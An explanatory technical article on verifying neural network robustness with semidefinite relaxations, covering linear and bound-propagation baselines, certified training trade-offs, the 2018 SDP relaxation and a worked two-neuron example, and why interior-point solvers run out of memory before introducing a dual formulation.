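# Certifying verification-agnostic neural networks with memory-efficient semidefinite programming

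## What a certificate is, and what makes a network verification-agnostic

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from some set, usually an infinite one. Testing any number of examples cannot prove this. One family of proofs uses semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation whose unknown is a matrix. These proofs are strong, but for years they covered only very small networks, because the standard solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) introduced SDP-FO, an algorithm whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. They designed it for "verification-agnostic" networks, which are networks that were not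 trained to be easy to verify.

Researchers want proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong after changes too small for a person to notice. Many defences have been proposed, and most failed when someone attacked them properly. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes one defence that was broken within five days, and seven from a single 2018 conference that one group broke. Surviving the known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will survive the next one. A proof that covers every permitted change also covers attacks that nobody has devised yet.

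### The property to prove

The networks here are feedforward: an input vector x₀ passes through the layers in order and never returns to an earlier one. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and replaces every negative entry of the result by zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, with ReLU(a) = max(a, 0). In symbols,

xᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ), for i = 0, …, L − 1.

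Convolutional layers fit the same form because a convolution is also a linear map. The activations are the values of all the neurons, including the input, and the vector x of length N lists them all. A classifier computes a score for each class as a linear function of the last layer's activations and predicts the class with the highest score.

The allowed inputs are those within a radius ε of a clean input x̄, such as a photograph. The ℓ∞ ball around x̄ contains every input in which no coordinate differs from x̄ by more than ε. For images, ε is often 2/255, which lets every colour value of every pixel change independently by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean distance from x̄, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the others change little. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, the easiest shape to compute with, and most results in this field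 concern it. Dathathri and colleagues present their method for boxes but note that it accepts any quadratic constraint on the input, including the ℓ2 ball.

Robustness then becomes an inequality. If y is the true class and y′ some other class, let

φ(x) = (score of y′) − (score of y).

The network is robust against confusing y with y′ if φ(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed input. Such an inequality is called a specification. An image classifier with ten classes has nine specifications per image, one for each wrong answer. If φ\* is the largest value of φ over the allowed inputs, the specification holds exactly when φ\* ≤ 0. In practice, researchers require a bound strictly below zero, which rules out ties. Other requirements can be written the same way, such as that a robot never enters an unsafe state or that a learned model of a physical system conserves energy. The function φ need not be linear.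 The semidefinite approach handles quadratic functions directly, whereas linear methods must first approximate them.

Finding φ\* exactly is hard. The input set and φ are simple, but the ReLUs between them make the maximisation non-convex, with many local peaks. The general problem is NP-hard, and every known method takes time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Most verifiers therefore look for an upper bound on φ\*. If the bound is negative, φ\* is negative too, and the bound is a certificate of robustness for that input. If the bound is positive, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Such a method is sound, because it never certifies a false specification, and incomplete, because it may fail to prove a true one.

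Attacks bound φ\* from below. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a point in the ball, takes a small step in the direction that raises φ fastest, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The final point is an allowed input, so φ\* is at least as large as the value of φ there. If that value is positive, the input is a counterexample. A negative value is inconclusive, since a better search might have found a positive one.

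Verified accuracy (many papers write "certified accuracy") is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness at the given radius. No sound method can prove robustness where PGD has found a counterexample, so the share of inputs for which PGD finds none is an upper limit on verified accuracy. The gap between the two percentages is the share of inputs whose robustness is undecided. A large gap may be due to a weak verifier or a weak attack.

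### Linear relaxations, and search

The oldest workable route to an upper bound is to replace each ReLU by linear inequalities. Suppose a neuron receives the number a and outputs z = ReLU(a), and suppose a earlier calculation has shown that a lies between s and t. The linear programming (LP) relaxation, in the form that Raghunathan and colleagues give, keeps three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ [(ReLU(t) − ReLU(s)) / (t − s)] · (a − s) + ReLU(s).

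If s and t have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off, and the conditions force z to equal its true value. If s < 0 < t, the third condition becomes z ≤ t(a − s)/(t − s), whose boundary is the straight line from (s, 0) to (t, t). The three lines then enclose a triangle whose lower two sides are the graph of the ReLU. Every true pair (a, z) lies in the triangle, along with many false ones. At a = 0, for example, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any z from 0 to −st/(t − s). Maximising φ over these larger sets is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. The method is sound because the program's optimum is always at least φ\*.

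A network with two inputs and two neurons, which Raghunathan and colleagues also use, shows the looseness. Let z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −ε and ε. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε. Each neuron's input ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the upper side of each triangle is z ≤ (a + 2ε)/2. Adding the two upper sides gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε, which can be as large as 3ε, and the linear program reaches that value. It therefore cannot prove that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5ε, though the statement is true. Choosing different lines would not help, since the triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU. The looseness comes from treating the neurons one at a time, and the semidefinite relaxation is tighter because it constrains them jointly.

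Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class is slow for large networks, so most people use bound propagation instead. CROWN, the best-known such method, keeps one lower line and one upper line per neuron and substitutes them backwards, layer by layer, until a linear function of the input alone bounds φ. The maximum of a linear function over a box can be found by adding up absolute values. The sum x₁ + 2ε above is such a calculation. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is cruder but needs even less computation, because it carries only a lower and an upper number for each neuron forward through the network. In the example it gives z₁ ≤ 2ε and z₂ ≤ 2ε separately, hence 4ε for the sum. Dathathri and colleagues point out that both kinds of bound propagation are special cases of the LP relaxation, so they share its limits. They also supply the activation bounds, the lower and upper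 limits on each neuron that tighter relaxations, including semidefinite ones, start from.

Exact answers require search. A mixed-integer program gives each undecided ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and adds the constraints z ≤ tδ and z ≤ a − s(1 − δ) to z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. This encoding is exact, but allowing δ to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again. Branch and bound searches the same on/off cases by splitting the problem on the sign of a neuron's input, bounding each half with a relaxation, discarding any half whose bound is already negative and splitting the rest again. In the two-neuron example, splitting on one neuron leaves the bound at 3ε, but splitting on both makes every ReLU linear, and the four cases together give the true value of 2ε. With n undecided neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. These methods are complete, meaning that with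 unlimited time they either prove a specification or refute it. In practice, even modern tools such as α,β-CROWN, which runs bound propagation inside branch and bound on graphics processors, time out on many images after ten or fifteen minutes each.

### Fitting the network to the verifier

One way around weak bounds is to train the network so that the verifier's bound is tight. Certified training does this by including the bound in the training objective. The ideal objective would be the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each training input, but computing it is as hard as computing φ\*. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the two usual substitutes as bounds on this loss. Adversarial training uses a lower bound, the loss at a point found by PGD, while certified training uses an upper bound computed from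 a verifier's relaxation.

Training with IBP, the loosest relaxation, has produced better networks than training with tighter linear relaxations. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of the loose bounds, which make the objective easier to optimise. Current methods combine the two substitutes for the worst loss. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises (1 − α) times the adversarial loss plus α times the IBP loss. This combination is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst loss, but the final claim still holds because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

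On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, De Palma compares each of his certified networks with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The certified networks have much higher verified accuracy but classify fewer unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 2/255, the adversarially trained network classifies 88.23% of unaltered test images correctly and the certified one 81.55%, while verified accuracy, measured on the first 500 test images, rises from 1.2% to 64.4%. At 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images falls much further, from 78.16% to 55.13%, while verified accuracy rises from zero to 35.8%.

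Melis and colleagues train their certified networks differently and get similar results. Clean accuracy falls from 88.67% to 79.21% at the smaller radius and from 73.55% to 53.69% at the larger. Elsewhere in the same paper, an adversarially trained network for the larger radius reaches 78.95%, which would make the loss about 25 points rather than 20. They tried to verify the first ten images on each adversarially trained network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and verified none.

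These figures probably make certified training look a little better than it is. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, observe that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same images they report results for, as De Palma did to stay comparable with earlier work. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were worse for every method they tried. They also object to summarizing the loss of clean accuracy with a single number, since each method offers a range of trade-offs between clean and verified accuracy. At 2/255, one of their best-tuned networks has 81.96% clean and 64.11% verified accuracy, while another has 79.87% and 64.54%, which is about two points less clean accuracy for under half a point more verified accuracy. None of these trade-offs comes near the clean accuracy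 of the adversarially trained networks.

De Palma's adversarially trained network at 2/255 withstood AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, on 73.26% of test images, and it may be robust on most of them. But the verifier, a branch-and-bound tool with up to 600 seconds per image, proved robustness on only 1.2% of test images. Nearly all the images that account for the difference are undecided, so the 1.2% does not measure how robust the network is.

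Randomized smoothing also avoids the problem. It leaves the trained network's weights unchanged and builds a new classifier around them, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. The averaged prediction provably cannot change within a certain distance of the input. Because the method estimates the averages by sampling, its certificate is probabilistic, and it works best for ℓ2 balls. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network deployed without noise. In practice, the network usually also needs training with noise for the smoothed version to be accurate.

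### Networks that nobody fitted to a verifier

Dathathri and colleagues define verification-agnostic models as those "trained in a manner agnostic to the verification algorithm". In their experiments, this means ordinary training, adversarial training or a mixture of the two, with no added term to make verification easier. Adversarial training counts as agnostic because nothing in the process rewards weights that give a tight relaxation, although training on the points where PGD makes the network err may well make it more robust.

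Raghunathan and colleagues earlier used the term "foreign networks" for networks not trained towards the certification procedure in use. That term is relative, because a network trained against one relaxation is still foreign to another. "Verification-agnostic" is stricter and describes the network without reference to a particular procedure.

Dathathri and colleagues give three reasons for certifying verification-agnostic networks even though certified training exists. The first is freedom in training. The procedures that produce the most accurate and empirically robust networks often produce ones that are hard to verify, and a verifier that could handle them would spare their users the losses described above. The second is that production systems often depend on highly specific training pipelines that their owners cannot easily change, so anyone who wants a guarantee about such a system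 has to take the network as it is.

The third reason, perhaps the most important in the long run, is that for many tasks nobody can write the specification down. A change in the lighting of a photograph, or in the skin tone of the person in it, does not correspond to a small box around the pixel values. Researchers have instead modelled such changes with a generative network, which turns a short vector of hidden variables into an image, and let the hidden variables range over a box. To prove that a classifier withstands every change of lighting, the verifier has to analyse the generator and the classifier joined end to end. Certified training of the classifier does not remove the difficulty, because the generator was trained to produce realistic images and is itself verification-agnostic, which makes it the kind of network that linear relaxations handle badly.

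How much robustness the LP method can prove depends on how the network was trained. Dathathri and colleagues report results for two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a network trained against a linear relaxation, the LP method proves robustness on 79.4% of test images, close to the upper limit of 81.2% given by PGD. For an adversarially trained network, it proves robustness on only 26.6%, although 93.4% survive PGD. The second network is very probably more robust, even though the LP method proves robustness on far fewer of its test images.

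A network is verification-agnostic if its training took no account of the verifier. This can be confused with solver-independence, which is a property of certificates. A certificate is solver-independent if a sceptic can check it without trusting the program that found it. Neither property implies the other. A mixed-integer solver may report that an agnostic network has no counterexample, but the user then has to trust that the search covered every case. A network from certified training may come with a proof that anyone can verify in a few lines of code. Semidefinite certification, as formulated by Dathathri and colleagues, involves both properties. It applies to agnostic networks because the relaxation is tight enough to give useful bounds for them. It can yield solver-independent certificates because it works with dual multipliers, which are non-negative weights on the problem's constraints,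 and any feasible choice of these weights gives a valid upper bound on φ\*, even if the solver hasn't finished.

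## The semidefinite relaxation of a ReLU network

The LP relaxation is loose because it replaces each ReLU separately. Raghunathan and colleagues start from a description of the ReLU that uses a product in place of a choice between two cases. If a neuron receives the number a, then z = ReLU(a) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z(z − a) = 0.

The equation forces z to be 0 or a, and the two inequalities force it to be the larger one. Some authors write z(z − a) ≤ 0 instead, which is equivalent because the two inequalities already make the product non-negative.

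The activation bounds also have a quadratic form. A number x lies between ℓ and u exactly when (x − ℓ)(x − u) ≤ 0, or, multiplied out,

x² ≤ (ℓ + u)x − ℓu.

For an input between −1 and 1, this constraint becomes x² ≤ 1. It is redundant in the exact problem, where ℓ ≤ x ≤ u already implies it, but in the relaxation it directly limits the size of x², and much of the relaxation's tightness depends on that limit.

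Every condition in the verification problem is now linear or quadratic in the activations, so the problem is a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP). It is as hard as before, because the equations z(z − a) = 0 are not convex, but QCQPs have a standard relaxation.

### Products as entries of a matrix

Take the smallest case, one input x and one neuron z = ReLU(x). Stack the number 1 and the two activations in a column vector v = (1, x, z), and let P = vvᵀ be the matrix of all their pairwise products:

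```
1    x    z
x    x²   xz
z    xz   z²
```

The first column contains the activations, the diagonal contains their squares, and the other entries are products of two different activations. P[xz] denotes the entry in the position of xz, and so on. The quadratic conditions are linear in these entries: z(z − x) = 0 becomes P[z²] = P[xz], and the activation bound becomes P[x²] ≤ (ℓ + u)P[x] − ℓu. A neuron with several inputs receives their weighted sum, and the product of z with that sum becomes the same weighted sum of entries of P. Raghunathan and colleagues omit the biases to keep the formulas short. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) includes them, which only adds a multiple of P[z] to each neuron's equation.

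The only difficult constraint left is that P must be a table of products, P = vvᵀ for a single vector v. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite, because cᵀPc = (c·v)² ≥ 0 for every vector c. It also has rank one, because every row is a multiple of vᵀ. Conversely, any positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in the top left corner is such a table. Of these conditions, only the rank-one condition is not convex, since the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two.

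The relaxation drops the rank-one condition, which leaves a convex semidefinite program that maximises a linear function of the entries of P, subject to linear constraints and P being positive semidefinite. Every true set of activations still gives an allowed matrix, so the optimum is at least φ\* and the method is sound. If some optimal P has rank one, its first column is a real set of activations that attains the bound, so the relaxation has solved the original problem. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) recall in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that, for QCQPs in general, the relaxation is exact if and only if it has a rank-one solution.

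The extra entries of P describe how neurons vary together. Suppose P is the average of vvᵀ over several true sets of activations. The relaxation allows this P because it is positive semidefinite and satisfies all the linear constraints, as each term does. Its first column holds the mean of each activation, and P[z₁z₂] − P[z₁]P[z₂] is the covariance of two neurons, which is positive if they tend to be large together and negative if one tends to be large when the other is small. For any allowed P, the same subtraction leaves a positive semidefinite matrix, as a covariance matrix must be. A point of the semidefinite relaxation is therefore a set of means and a table of covariances, while a point of the LP relaxation is only a set of means.

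The positive semidefinite condition requires cᵀPc ≥ 0 for every vector c, and each c gives one linear inequality in the entries of P. *(DNN)²* (2026) points out that a linear program would need infinitely many constraints to do the same. The relaxation can still be loose, because some allowed matrices are not averages of true activations.

### Activations as vectors

Any positive semidefinite matrix can be factored as P = VVᵀ, so its entries are the dot products between the rows of V. Each activation then becomes a vector, written in bold, and the number 1 becomes a vector **e** of length one. An activation's original value is its vector's component along **e**, so x = **e**·**x** and z = **e**·**z**. Zhang (2020) states in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that the rank-one condition holds when all the vectors lie on the same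 line as **e**. Dropping this condition lets the vectors point in other directions.

The ReLU equation becomes **z**·(**z** − **a**) = 0, which says that **z** is at right angles to **z** − **a**. By the theorem about the angle in a semicircle, **z** lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **a**. Completing the square gives the same sphere as ‖**z** − **a**/2‖ = ‖**a**/2‖. Its highest point in the direction of **e** is the height of the centre plus the radius, so

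**e**·**z** ≤ (**e**·**a** + ‖**a**‖)/2.

If **a** lies along **e**, then ‖**a**‖ = |**e**·**a**| and the right-hand side is exactly ReLU(a). Otherwise **z** can overshoot the true output by (‖**a**‖ − |**e**·**a**|)/2, so the relaxation gets looser as **a** turns away from the line through **e**.

The quadratic form of the activation bounds matters because it confines **x** to a ball with centre ((ℓ + u)/2)**e** and radius (u − ℓ)/2, which limits both the length of **x** and how far it can tilt away from the direction of **e**.

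For a single neuron, the semidefinite relaxation is never tighter than the triangle, and it can be looser. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3 and is currently 0. The ball allows ‖**a**‖² up to 3, so z can reach √3/2, about 0.87, whereas the triangle allows only 0.75. The semidefinite relaxation gains its advantage when several neurons depend on the same inputs.

### The two-neuron example worked out

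In the network from the previous section with ε = 1, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the neurons are z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The task is to maximise z₁ + z₂.

The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2. If both neurons are on, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If both are off, the sum is 0. The input (1, 0) attains the maximum, since it gives z₁ = z₂ = 1.

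For the LP relaxation, the earlier bound x₁ + 2ε becomes x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The input (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5 satisfies every constraint and attains this bound, so the optimum is 3.

For the semidefinite relaxation, the input bounds say ‖**x**₁‖ ≤ 1 and ‖**x**₂‖ ≤ 1. Write **a**₁ = **x**₁ + **x**₂ and **a**₂ = **x**₁ − **x**₂. Applying the sphere inequality to both neurons and adding gives

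**e**·(**z**₁ + **z**₂) ≤ **e**·**x**₁ + (‖**a**₁‖ + ‖**a**₂‖)/2.

The two lengths are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides **x**₁ and **x**₂, so their squares satisfy

‖**a**₁‖² + ‖**a**₂‖² = 2‖**x**₁‖² + 2‖**x**₂‖² ≤ 4.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. Since **e**·**x**₁ ≤ 1, the whole expression is at most 1 + √2, about 2.41.

The relaxation attains this value. Let **f** be a unit vector perpendicular to **e**, and set **x**₁ = **e** and **x**₂ = **f**. Then **a**₁ = **e** + **f** and **a**₂ = **e** − **f** both have length √2. The points farthest along **e** on the two spheres are **z**₁ = 1.21**e** + 0.5**f** and **z**₂ = 1.21**e** − 0.5**f**, where 1.21 is (1 + √2)/2 rounded. Their components along **e** add up to 1 + √2, so this value is the relaxation's exact optimum. It is low enough to prove z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5, which the LP relaxation cannot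 do.

The parallelogram identity constrains the neurons jointly. For both outputs to reach 1.5, as they do in the linear program, **a**₁ and **a**₂ would both need length 2, so their squared lengths would add up to 8, but the inputs allow only 4. Either neuron could have a wide range by itself, but both cannot at once because they share the same two inputs.

In terms of means and covariances, the optimal matrix has x₁ fixed at 1, while x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1, as if it were +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The covariance of z₁ and z₂ is −0.25, so one tends to go up when the other goes down. In the real network, those two inputs give outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a mean of 1 for each neuron. The relaxation allows a mean of 1.21 because it constrains only means and pairwise products, which don't have to match any real distribution of activations.

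### How the gap grows with size

Raghunathan and colleagues extend the example to a layer with d inputs between −1 and 1 and m neurons whose weights are each randomly chosen to be +1 or −1. They bound the sum of the neurons' outputs. The linear program's bound is always at least md/2. When every input is 0, each neuron receives 0, but because the value it receives can range from −d to d, the triangle allows an output of d/2.

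With very high probability, the semidefinite optimum is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. As before, the right angle gives ‖**z**‖ ≤ ‖**a**‖ for each neuron. The squares of the lengths ‖**a**‖ add up to at most d times the square of the weight matrix's norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For random signs, this norm is of order √m + √d. The sum of m numbers is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the bound.

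When the layer has as many neurons as inputs, the linear bound grows like d² and the semidefinite bound grows no faster than d√d. The true maximum grows at least as fast as d√d, because an input of random signs gives each neuron a value of typical size √d, and about half of these values are positive. So for wide random layers the semidefinite bound grows at the same rate as the true maximum, while the linear bound grows faster. However, trained weights are not random, and the result covers only one hidden layer.

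### Several layers

For a deeper network, the vector v contains the activations of all the layers, and each layer contributes the same constraints as the hidden layer described above. P has 1 + N rows, where N is the number of activations. A network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons has N = 1,134, so P has about 645,000 distinct entries.

The hidden layers also need activation bounds, since their activations are the inputs of the next layer. Raghunathan and colleagues compute them by interval arithmetic, as in IBP. The program is well defined without these bounds, because the limits on the input already limit everything after it. But in their experiments, leaving the bounds out of the intermediate layers left more than 90% of the test images uncertified. This happens because, without a bound on their length, the vectors for the hidden activations can lean a little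 further at each layer, and the overshoot accumulates.

### The 2018 experiment on foreign networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three fully connected MNIST classifiers, none of them trained with it. They took two from earlier work on certified training, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these was trained with a penalty on an upper bound on the network's gradient, a semidefinite bound different from the new relaxation. The other was trained against a linear relaxation. They trained the third themselves, with the 200, 100 and 50 hidden neurons mentioned above, on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under a 40-step PGD attack of radius 0.3. It is the only verification-agnostic network of the three.

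They then tried to certify each network on the same 1,000 random test images, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The competitors were the LP relaxation and the gradient bound, which works only for networks with one hidden layer. As verified accuracy, the results are:

| | Trained with the gradient bound | Trained against an LP relaxation | Adversarially trained |
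|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from PGD | 85% | 82% | 91% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| LP relaxation | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Gradient bound | 65% | 7% | not applicable |

Each of the two older methods did well only on the network trained for it. The semidefinite relaxation came within nine percentage points of the PGD limit on all three networks, and it beat each older method even on that method's own network. Tjeng and Tedrake's concurrent mixed-integer method, which uses exact search, left 30% of images uncertified on the first network, compared with 20% for the semidefinite relaxation.

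Neurons that switch between on and off within the allowed inputs partly explain the LP relaxation's failures. The relaxation is tight where neurons do not switch, and training against it produces such neurons. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden neurons switch in the LP-trained network, compared with 75% in the one trained with the gradient bound.

The LP figures may still be too low. Dathathri and colleagues later applied an LP relaxation to the same networks, using 500 test images, and verified 39.5% on the first network and the 26.6% already mentioned on the third. Part of the difference on the third network could come from interval arithmetic, which gives wide ranges, and so wide triangles, in the deeper layers. Interval arithmetic cannot explain the difference on the first network, because there it gives the exact range of every hidden neuron. The semidefinite results are much higher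 than both sets of LP figures.

On the adversarially trained network, 9% of the images withstood PGD but were not certified. To find out whether these images were robust, Raghunathan and colleagues measured the margin by which the correct class still led after the attack. The margin averaged 4.5 on certified images and 1.2 on uncertified ones, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified images. But much of the gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under PGD came from the verifier. When Dathathri and colleagues used the same relaxation with tighter activation bounds from CROWN, verified accuracy on this network rose from 82% to 91.0%, within 2.4 points of the PGD upper bound on their sample.

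With the commercial solver MOSEK on a four-core processor, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about 5. At 25 minutes each, 1,000 images take more than 17 days on one machine. Raghunathan and colleagues could not test convolutional networks because the available solvers could not handle the large matrices these networks require.

### Other activation functions

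The construction needs only quadratic conditions that the activation function satisfies, so it is not limited to the ReLU. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used this in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* to build a method called DeepSDP. DeepSDP replaces the activation functions with quadratic inequalities between each neuron's input and output. Anything proved about this looser description also holds for the real network.

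For the sigmoid and tanh functions, the main inequality comes from their slope. A straight line between any two points on either curve has a slope between 0 and 1. If inputs a and b give outputs φ(a) and φ(b), then

(φ(a) − φ(b)) (φ(a) − φ(b) − (a − b)) ≤ 0.

The ReLU also satisfies this, but the equation z(z − a) = 0 determines its output exactly. Smooth functions have no such equation, so their description is looser. Fazlyab and colleagues tighten it by using the known range of each neuron's input to narrow the permitted slopes.

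DeepSDP multiplies the inequalities by non-negative weights and adds them up, a technique from control theory called the S-procedure. It writes each inequality for the inputs and neurons as "something ≥ 0" and the specification as "something ≤ 0". The property holds if some choice of weights makes the sum of all these terms, including the specification, at most zero for every vector. For a true set of activations, the input and neuron terms are non-negative, so the specification term must then be at most zero. A quadratic expression is at most zero for every vector exactly when its matrix is negative semidefinite, so finding the weights is again a semidefinite program. Azuma and colleagues show that this program is the dual of a lifted relaxation like the one above, with extra constraints on pairs of neurons.

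Those extra constraints apply the slope inequality to two different neurons, which is valid because every neuron uses the same function. In the two-neuron example they change nothing, since the optimal vectors already satisfy them. This agrees with experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues, in which coupling neurons within a layer did not help but coupling neurons in different layers did.

One comparison of the methods used random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, averaging over 100 networks for each depth. With one hidden layer, the true maximum averaged 1.07, and the bounds were 1.12 from DeepSDP, 1.13 from the 2018 relaxation and 1.81 from an LP relaxation. With two layers, the true maximum averaged 2.04 and the bounds were 2.52, 2.74 and 7.62. No exact values are reported for deeper networks because the mixed-integer solver's running time grew too quickly. At five layers, DeepSDP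 gave 218.8, the 2018 relaxation 266.3 and the LP relaxation 3,004.9. Without the true maximum, we can't tell how loose the two semidefinite bounds are at that depth. The LP bound is more than ten times the true maximum, because the true maximum can't exceed DeepSDP's bound.

The number of pair constraints grows with the square of the number of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues concede that coupling every pair is infeasible even for medium-sized networks. They found that most pairs were redundant, but they could not tell in advance which ones would tighten the bound.

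## Why interior-point solvers run out of memory, and the dual form that avoids it

Raghunathan and colleagues solved their relaxation with an interior-point method, the standard way to solve a semidefinite program to high accuracy. The method starts from a matrix strictly inside the allowed set and takes Newton steps towards the optimum, while a penalty keeps it away from the boundary. According to *Conic Optimization Theory* (2017), practical implementations almost always need only tens of steps. But each step is computationally demanding because it requires solving a large system of linear equations.

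### Counting the memory

For a network with N activations, the matrix P has about N² entries. If the solver treats every entry as an unknown, it has about N² equations in N² unknowns, so the table of coefficients has about N⁴ entries. The time to factor this table grows as the cube of its number of rows, or about N⁶. Dathathri and colleagues give these growth rates and estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need roughly 10 petabytes of memory.

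The paper's memory figure can be reproduced by counting entries. P is symmetric, so with N = 10,000 it has about 5 × 10⁷ distinct entries, and the table of coefficients has the square of that, 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The table is also symmetric, so the solver can store half of it, which takes 10 petabytes at eight bytes per number (double precision). Storing the full N² × N² table would take 80 petabytes. By comparison, a single dense N × N matrix takes 0.8 gigabytes, and a vector with one number per activation takes 80 kilobytes.

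The fourth power is a worst case. Most interior-point solvers first eliminate the matrix unknowns, which leaves a smaller system (the Schur complement equation) with one unknown per constraint. For an n × n matrix and m constraints, *An Optimal-Storage Approach to Semidefinite Programming using Approximate Complementarity* (2019) gives a memory requirement of at least order n² + m + m², excluding the problem's data. *RepLAB* (2019) gives a time of order m³ for factoring the smaller system. The memory bound becomes order N⁴ and the factoring time order N⁶ when m is about N², which is the case if DeepSDP couples every pair of neurons.

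The 2018 relaxation has far fewer constraints. Each hidden neuron adds three for its ReLU, each activation adds at most one for its bounds, and one more fixes the corner of P at 1. The MNIST network with N = 1,134 therefore has about 2,200 constraints, and the resulting system fits in about 40 megabytes, compared with 1.65 terabytes under the N⁴ count. Since Raghunathan and colleagues solved this case on a four-core processor, their solver almost certainly used the smaller system.

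At N = 10,000, four constraints per activation would give a system of about 13 gigabytes, which a server can hold, so time becomes the greater obstacle. For problems of this kind, *(DNN)²* gives the time per step as order n³, while a comparison in *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) implies that a standard solver's total time grows like n⁴. If the 25 minutes per image at N = 1,134 grew with the cube of N, one image would take about 12 days at N = 10,000, or three and a half months if it grew with the fourth power. The petabyte figure therefore probably overstates the memory that a well-chosen formulation needs, but interior-point methods are still impractical for certifying hundreds of images on a network of this size.

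Any method that stores P needs at least about N² memory, even when the optimal P has rank one and a vector of N numbers would describe it completely. But a certificate requires only an upper bound on φ\*, which the dual problem provides without constructing P.

### Weighting the constraints

Write every constraint of the exact problem in the form q(x) ≥ 0. A neuron with input a and output z contributes

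z ≥ 0, z − a ≥ 0, −z(z − a) ≥ 0,

and an activation x with bounds ℓ and u contributes (u − x)(x − ℓ) ≥ 0. As in DeepSDP's S-procedure, the Lagrangian adds all of these to the specification, each with a non-negative multiplier λⱼ:

𝓛(x, λ) = φ(x) + Σ λⱼqⱼ(x).

For a true set of activations, no added term is negative, so 𝓛(x, λ) ≥ φ(x). The largest value of 𝓛 over any set that contains all the true activations is therefore an upper bound on φ\*, whatever the multipliers are. The multipliers make the bound useful by penalising values of x that break the constraints. (The paper by Dathathri and colleagues prints the constraint terms with the opposite signs, which would suit a lower bound on a minimum.)

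The specification and the constraints are at most quadratic, so the Lagrangian has the form

𝓛(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½xᵀH(λ)x,

where the number c, the vector g and the symmetric matrix H are the specification's own coefficients plus a weighted sum of the constraints' coefficients.

Next, rescale the activations. Subtracting the midpoint of each activation's range and dividing by half its width makes every activation lie between −1 and 1. This changes c, g and H but not the values of 𝓛. With v = (1, x) and

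```
M(λ) =   0      g(λ)ᵀ
         g(λ)   H(λ)
```

the Lagrangian becomes c(λ) + ½vᵀM(λ)v. The factor ½ is right for the linear part because g appears twice in M.

Every entry of v now satisfies vᵢ² ≤ 1. For the rescaled activations this repeats the activation bounds, and for the leading 1 it is trivial. Adding these redundant constraints with weights ½κᵢ ≥ 0 gives, for every true set of activations,

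φ(x) ≤ c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ − ½vᵀ(diag(κ) − M(λ))v,

where diag(κ) is the matrix with the numbers κᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If diag(κ) − M(λ) is positive semidefinite, the last term is never positive, and

φ\* ≤ c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ.

The bound now depends only on the multipliers, not on the activations. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound.

### The eigenvalue shift

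A first-order method repeatedly moves the multipliers a short way in a direction that lowers the bound. A step may break the positive semidefinite condition, and the usual remedy is to project back onto the allowed set. Projecting a matrix onto the positive semidefinite matrices requires a full eigendecomposition, which takes memory of order N² and time of order N³ at every step.

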